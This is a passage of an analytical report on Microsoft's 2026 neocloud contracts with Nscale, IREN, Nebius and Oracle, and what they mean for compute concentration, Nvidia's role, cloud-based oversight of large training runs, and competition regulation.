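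It is also unclear whether the delays reduced Microsoft's spending for the full year. *Microsoft recorta neoclouds* (Blanco, 2026) reports Hood as saying that some GPU contracts would now start in the first half of 2027. Microsoft's financial year runs from July to June, so moving a lease from September to March, for example, leaves the annual total unchanged. But ServerNews reports that Microsoft cut its annual forecast by $5 billion. Either some of the spending was dropped or delayed past June, or ServerNews applied the quarterly shortfall, which is almost the same amount, to the whole year.

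### Loughton, Texas and Oracle

On 18 October the *Telegraph* reported that Microsoft had withdrawn from Loughton, the Essex site where Nscale was to install about 23,000 GPUs. Microsoft confirmed the withdrawal the next day. Nscale had expected electricity by the end of 2026, but officials had told it that the grid could not supply the site until the 2030s. Darren Hardman, who runs Microsoft in Britain and Ireland, told CNBC that the decision had to do with Nscale's access to power.

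Contracted offers to connect large users to Britain's grid rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, with data centres accounting for at least 80 GW, Ingham reports. Some of those projects are speculative, and the energy regulator has proposed a refundable fee to discourage them. The fee would be between about £12 million and £36 million for a 50 MW site like Loughton. It might shorten the queue for connections, but probably not soon enough to help a project due in early 2027.

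Microsoft said its decision "relates to a single site" and that it remained committed to working with Nscale, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). Nscale said the grid problem had "no impact on our other contracts" and that it was looking for another power source for Loughton. The financial loss was small. At $79,000 to $119,000 per chip, the range for Nscale's European sites, Loughton would have brought in $1.8 billion to $2.7 billion, or 4% to 6% of the $43.8 billion in Nscale's prospectus. The decision was more embarrassing for the British government, whose previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, had promoted Loughton as the country's largest sovereign AI data centre.

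Microsoft kept its contract for Nscale's site in Texas but turned down an expansion there. The *Financial Times* and Reuters reported in early November that the expansion would have more than doubled Microsoft's business at the site. According to ServerNews' summary of the Reuters report, Microsoft made the decision months earlier, before Nscale filed for its share sale in September. Reuters' source said Nscale was already talking to other large customers about the space. Blanco describes the decision as a failure to renew the Texas contract, but that cannot be right because the contract was nowhere near its end. Nscale was due to start delivering there only in the third quarter of 2026.

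It is unclear whether Microsoft ever had a right to that expansion. Reuters' source described an option, as Nscale had done in October 2025. Nscale withdrew that description in a correction dated 5 November 2026, just as reports of the declined option appeared. Both accounts could be roughly true if Nscale offered Microsoft the extra capacity without being obliged to, and journalists called the offer an option. Microsoft may instead have held some contractual right that Nscale's correction describes too narrowly. Nscale had good reason to be careful, since a company selling shares can face lawsuits over misleading statements. In either case, Nscale lost no signed revenue when Microsoft passed up the possible expansion.

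Oracle's case is different because Microsoft had already been using its capacity for some time. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had declined to renew a contract with Oracle for AI computing and had been switching off the rented machines over recent months. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026) quotes people who said the chips were an older Nvidia generation and no longer met Microsoft's specifications. Oracle is a large software and cloud company rather than a neocloud, and nobody accused it of delivering late.

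Oracle replied that demand for older GPUs was strong. In September it had said that it was renewing contracts for four-year-old chips at 20% above their original price. IREN's profit depends on what its site earns after Microsoft's five-year contract ends. Oracle's renewals suggest that old chips can still be rented out at good prices, though Microsoft's exit suggests that the first customer may not renew.

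### The wider review

Bloomberg on 5 November and CNBC on 6 November, both citing unnamed people, reported that Microsoft was reconsidering its neocloud suppliers as a group. Bloomberg focused on IREN, Nebius and Nscale. Microsoft was dropping some projects it considered risky and debating whether to sign new agreements, according to EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026). CNBC's list of Microsoft's partners also included CoreWeave, Lambda and another neocloud, Chronoscale. Its sources said Microsoft wanted to prioritise its own data centres but had not yet decided which suppliers to stop using.

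Microsoft neither confirmed nor denied the review. It told CNBC that it values flexibility and combines its own data centres with leased buildings and outside suppliers. It had said much the same when it announced the West Virginia letter in March. On the Childress delays, it said only that large infrastructure plans change with circumstances. IREN declined to comment on the delays.

格隆汇's *微软已退出三个Nscale项目* (2026), a short item from a Chinese financial news service, reported that Microsoft had left three Nscale projects but did not name them. Loughton and the Texas expansion would account for two, and the third is most likely the one in the West Virginia letter, but this is a guess.

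The contracts still in force were far larger than anything Microsoft had dropped. Nebius's was worth $17.4 billion, IREN's $9.7 billion and Nscale's about $41 billion, excluding Loughton. These total roughly $68 billion at face value before counting CoreWeave or Lambda, so Microsoft's signed commitments were probably higher in late 2026 than the "more than $60 billion" of a year earlier. The total includes some maximum contract values, and Microsoft has already paid part of it.

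Microsoft also has a strong reason to keep these contracts. It signed them before prices rose and would probably have to pay more for replacements, so waiting a few months for a late building is usually better. At Loughton the wait would have been years, and the contract there is the only signed neocloud contract that Microsoft is definitely known to have ended in 2026. The review therefore seems more likely to reduce new contracts and expansions than to end many existing ones.

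IREN and Nebius shares each fell about 20% on 5 November. By the next day, even after a partial recovery, shares in those two companies and CoreWeave had lost nearly half their value in a month, according to Blanco. Microsoft was only part of the reason, because CoreWeave's shares had already dropped 25% in the week before the Loughton news, and the Australian neocloud Firmus had abandoned its share sale for lack of buyers.

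### Nscale's postponed share sale

Nscale (2026) filed for a share sale in New York on 18 September, hoping to raise up to $3 billion. In early December, 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026) reported that the company had postponed the sale until 2027, most likely March. Management had wanted a valuation above $30 billion, but investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion, not much more than the $14.6 billion valuation at which Nscale had raised money in March 2026.

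The delay leaves a large gap in Nscale's financing plans. The company has to raise at least $30 billion in debt and equity for the Anthropic project alone, and Anthropic may end that contract if financing or construction is late. Nscale had said its resources would last at least twelve months, but in November it said it would need more funding in 2027. It has also slowed hiring until the sale is complete.

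Nscale has to finish Microsoft's sites under the same pressure. Its 240 MW data centre in Texas has some protection because Nvidia, a major shareholder in Nscale, agreed to guarantee up to $860 million of the lease payments, according to measuredai. The guarantee makes Nscale less likely to lose the building but does not pay for the chips.

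## What the deals show about control of AI computing power

Nscale supplies the GPUs in its Texas data centre, but Microsoft decides what runs on them while its contract lasts. These GPUs count as Nscale's in a tally of AI chips by owner, but as Microsoft's in a tally by who has the right to use them. Measures of compute concentration, the degree to which a few companies hold most AI computing power, can differ greatly between the two methods.

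### Counting chips by owner and by user

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Suppose five companies own all the AI chips, with shares of 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 2,800. If the largest company rents all the chips owned by the three smallest, the index based on ownership stays at 2,800, but the largest company now controls the use of 70% of the chips. The index based on use is 4,900 + 900 = 5,800.

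Renting can also reduce concentration. If the largest company instead rents half of its chips to a newcomer that owns none, the shares by user are 30%, 20%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and the index falls to 2,000. Microsoft both rents chips from neoclouds and rents out chips to AI labs.

The best public estimates of who owns AI chips come from the research group Epoch AI, which measures them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, the leading chip of 2023. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google first with about a quarter of the total, and all Chinese companies together at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

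The table sets those figures beside the estimates of use in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Company | H100-equivalents owned, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents used by its AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 1.58 million (Google DeepMind) |
| Microsoft | roughly 3.5 million (inferred) | — |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 1.0 million (Meta Superintelligence Labs) |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | none |
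| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.55 million | 0.62 million |
| OpenAI | very few | 1.74 million |
| Anthropic | very few | 1.19 million |

The Microsoft figure is an inference from Epoch AI's methodology, which assumes that Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spend on Nvidia chips in a ratio of about 3 to 2 to 1. The same ratio gives Oracle about 1.2 million and leaves about 2.2 million for Amazon. With those figures, the concentration index by owner is about 1,250, well below the threshold for "highly concentrated".

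Microsoft's rentals have little effect on the index. Microsoft accounted for about two thirds of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, and crediting it with the same share of CoreWeave's chips raises the index by about 90 points. This overstates Microsoft's share, because many of CoreWeave's newest machines went to other customers. Crediting the chips that Microsoft rents out to its customers would lower the index. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and if a million of its H100-equivalents came from Microsoft's own stock, crediting them to OpenAI would lower the index by about 125 points.

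Use of AI computing power may become more concentrated than ownership. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five labs in the table used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. If their share started at 20% and their computing power grew a third faster than the world's, they would be using about 80% within five years. The calculation is only an illustration, and the two labs would run into the limits of chip production before reaching that share.

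### How easily rented chips change hands

Almost any AI company can use a given GPU, so the main obstacle to reassigning it is the contract. Capacity is quite easy to reassign before delivery. In April 2026 OpenAI pulled out of projects with Nscale in Norway and Britain, and Microsoft took over the Norwegian one, according to 李's *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*. A company can even rent a working data centre to a competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which xAI had built for its own models and which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

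Once the rental starts, the owner usually can't take the chips back early. According to 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis blamed Google's weaker position in mid-2026 partly on a deal to supply Anthropic with up to a million Google chips, which had no clause for recovering them. If SemiAnalysis is right, Google ran short of chips for its own AI lab despite owning more AI chips than anyone else.

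As the customer, Microsoft has more freedom. It can move a rented machine from its own research to an Azure customer, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that Microsoft re-rents some neocloud capacity. A lab has less control over chips that a cloud company uses to run the lab's models for the cloud's own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says that the lab may be unable to switch those chips to research, even if it earns money from them.

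### Capacity that Microsoft's competitors cannot rent

The neocloud deals can be read as extending Microsoft's control, because long contracts take scarce capacity off the market. Microsoft rented capacity at sites that already had power and must pay for the machines for years, so a competitor can't get that capacity just by offering the supplier more.

Microsoft's 2025 contracts with Nebius, Nscale and IREN are large by neocloud standards. Excluding Loughton, they cover roughly 345,000 GB300s. Epoch AI counts the previous model, the GB200, as about 2.5 H100s, and the GB300 has similar 8-bit speed. At that rate, the contracts cover about 860,000 H100-equivalents, as much as CoreWeave's entire stock at the end of 2025.

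Microsoft's contracts with these five companies cover a small share of the world's AI computing capacity. The capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At that rate, the world would have something like 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and the contracts would account for less than 2% of them.

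Microsoft's exclusive rights also cover particular machines, not the whole supplier. The published terms don't stop Nebius or IREN from building another data hall for Google. And Microsoft has given up a lot of capacity that a company trying to corner the market would have kept. It passed up the CoreWeave option that OpenAI then took, and the Texas expansion that Nscale is now offering to others.

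Azure gives Microsoft a stronger kind of control, because the AI labs need its computing capacity. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying a further $250 billion of Azure services, and the next month Anthropic committed to $30 billion. Together, these commitments are about four times the face value of Microsoft's contracts with Nebius, IREN and Nscale. Microsoft can use the capacity it rents from neoclouds to serve the labs, or to free space for them in its own data centers, and it sets the terms on which the labs get the machines.

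But the labs can rent capacity from other companies. In the same October agreement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new capacity. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026. Microsoft looks more like a very large wholesaler of computing power than a company that controls who gets it.

### Suppliers that now serve Microsoft's competitors

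Microsoft's money may instead have spread control by creating suppliers for other companies. CoreWeave is the clearest example. It used Microsoft's early contracts to borrow and grow, then signed OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as customers. Nscale is following the same path, though most of its business is contracted but not yet delivered.

Microsoft provided about 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, according to 金融界's *1034亿美元合同，微软(MSFT.US)和Anthropic合计占85%* (2026). That revenue was only $33 million, but having Microsoft as a customer helped Nscale secure far more in debt. Four commercial banks and Norway's export finance agency committed $790 million of debt for the Narvik site, where Microsoft is the customer, according to The Next Web (2026).

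Anthropic's six-year contract with Nscale for the West Virginia campus is worth up to $44.6 billion and covers about 460 MW. Microsoft had dropped its own plan for the site during the summer, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. Nscale plans to install Vera Rubin chips in the first of three buildings, and the first chips should start running in late 2027.

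Anthropic's contract costs about $16 million per megawatt a year, compared with $9.7 million for Microsoft's contract with IREN. Part of the difference pays for newer chips, and part probably reflects the rise in prices, so Anthropic got the space that Microsoft gave up, but on worse terms than Microsoft had in 2025.

Nscale now depends on two customers rather than one. Rijo (2026), in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, reports that Nscale had $103.4 billion of contracts at the end of August. Microsoft and Anthropic accounted for up to $88.4 billion of that, or 85%, in nearly equal parts.

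Nscale also has to build almost all of the capacity it has agreed to supply. Its contracts totalled $105.8 billion by mid-November, but only $6.4 billion of that came from contracts already active, according to *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic can leave its contract if the machines are late or prove unreliable.

The deals have spread control of AI computing power to only a few other buyers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta can now get capacity without asking Microsoft. A university or a small start-up gains much less, because suppliers that borrow against their contracts prefer customers who can commit to spending billions of dollars.

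### Nvidia as supplier, shareholder and guarantor

Most of the money for chips goes to Nvidia, whichever company rents the machines. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Neoclouds depend on it more than the hyperscalers do, because Google and Amazon design their own chips.

Nvidia also finances its customers. It owns about 9.3% of Nebius and bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares in January 2026. Under a September 2025 agreement initially worth $6.3 billion, it must also pay for capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. It committed $2 billion of the more than $3 billion in convertible financing that Nscale agreed to in September 2026, and guaranteed some of Nscale's rent. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn described Nvidia in a headline as the matchmaker in a $35 billion contract between Anthropic and Lambda.

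These investments keep in business a group of buyers that compete with the hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, and the five largest customers for over half. Selling to more neoclouds makes Nvidia less reliant on a few companies that are trying to replace its chips.

Nvidia's shares in these companies don't appear to give it control. It owns 9.3% of Nebius, too little to outvote the other owners, and will be the only holder of a class of Nscale shares that carry no votes. Its power comes from deciding who gets chips first. Even Nscale, in which Nvidia has invested $2 billion, can't count on deliveries, and it warns investors that Nvidia has no duty to give it priority, good prices or early access to new products.

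Nvidia's power also has limits. Hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less than neoclouds for Nvidia servers, which suggests that the biggest buyers can bargain. Google's own chips make up almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents, and Amazon's Trainium chips probably accounted for about half of Anthropic's computing capacity, measured by power, at the end of 2025. But Microsoft had no alternative to Nvidia for its neocloud contracts, nearly all of which specify GB300s.

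A fall in Nvidia's investment may soon show how much neoclouds depend on it. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, the day Nscale filed its amended prospectus, and Dina cites a report that investors expect Nvidia to make fewer deals. If the investors are right, Nscale would have to find more of its financing elsewhere, and customers' contracts would matter even more to its lenders.

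### Who can see or stop a training run

Control of chips also matters to governments that want to know who is training very powerful AI models. If a lab rents from Azure, and Azure runs the work on machines it rents from a neocloud, each company in the chain would normally know and be able to do different things.

| Company | What it can see | How it could stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| AI lab | the code, data, model and purpose | end the job |
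| Microsoft, through Azure | the lab's identity, the number of chips, the hours and the network traffic | suspend the account or withdraw the machines |
| Neocloud | Microsoft's name, power use, temperatures and hardware faults | cut the power or network, probably in breach of contract |
| Nvidia | orders, deliveries and requests for support | refuse future chips and support |

Nvidia has the least control over a computing run that has already started. It said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. A neocloud can physically stop the run but may not know whose it is. Besides the lab, only Microsoft would normally know both who the customer is and how much computing it is using.

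Heim and colleagues' *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes using that position for oversight. Cloud companies would secure their data centres, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce rules by refusing service. They wouldn't need to read a customer's code. They could use information they mostly have already, such as the number of chips and how they communicate, to help tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and to estimate how much computing a job used.

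California's law on the most advanced AI models applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train one. A GB300 chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that, or about 10¹⁵ a second. At that rate, the 104,000 chips planned for Nscale's Texas site would pass the threshold in about 11 days, and the 12,600 at Sines in about three months. A developer would find it hard to hide a job of this size from the company that provides the machines.

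A lab could still divide a training run between several cloud providers so that none of them sees the total. Subcontracting creates a similar problem. If a rule required Nscale to check its customer's identity, Microsoft would pass the check, and Nscale would learn nothing about the lab using the computing power. The rule would have to require Microsoft to check the lab itself or to give Nscale the information.

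The scheme is weakest when Microsoft trains models itself, as it may do with the Nebius chips. Microsoft is then both the cloud company and the developer, and Nebius, the only outsider that could notice a large training run, has little reason to challenge such a large customer.

### Rules for cloud providers

The United States matters most here because 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone there, according to Bogaart and colleagues. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers train large models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not finalized the rule by the end of 2025. Even if it had taken effect, the rule would not have covered American labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

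A separate requirement to report large training runs and computing clusters was based on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Export controls restrict where companies can send advanced chips, but Epoch AI notes that as of early 2026 they still allowed Chinese companies to rent such chips in other countries.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have regulated cloud providers directly. It would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers, assess whether they planned to train a very large model, and be able to shut the work down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A narrower law that took effect in January 2026 places its safety duties on developers. The European Union's AI Act also relies on developers, who must notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations.

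These rules can work without help from cloud companies as long as developers report honestly. The main practical argument for involving cloud companies is that regulators could check developers' reports against records from Azure or a neocloud. The main argument against is that customers would have to trust their supplier with more information about their business, and Microsoft also sells competing AI products.

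### What competition authorities have found

Regulators have looked much harder at Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI than at its contracts with neoclouds. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained shares of revenue, some rights to be consulted or to exercise control, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds.

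The FTC staff warned that such terms could make it harder for labs to switch clouds and for other developers to get computing power, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. The FTC had also opened a broader antitrust investigation of Microsoft in late 2024, covering its cloud, AI and software licensing businesses, according to press reports.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had strong influence over OpenAI but did not control it. The CMA reached this view partly because OpenAI had depended less on Microsoft for computing power since Microsoft stopped being its exclusive supplier that January. OpenAI's first contract with CoreWeave followed five days after the decision. Neoclouds therefore helped Microsoft's case, because it is harder to argue that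 Microsoft controls a lab that has other suppliers.

In July 2025 the CMA finished a separate investigation of the British cloud market. Microsoft and Amazon each had 30% to 40% of customer spending, and the CMA found that Microsoft's software licensing put rival clouds at a disadvantage. It recommended further investigations that could lead to special rules for both companies, and planned to consider in early 2026 whether to open them.

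None of these inquiries focused on the right to use other companies' chips. Merger law mainly concerns who controls a business, and a five-year rental contract normally leaves the supplier independent, even if one customer takes everything at a site. That could change if the neoclouds run out of money. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that dominant companies could absorb weakened rivals after a crash unless regulators act first. Microsoft would be an obvious buyer for a failed supplier's data centres because it already rents the machines in some of them, and the authorities could review such a purchase as a merger.
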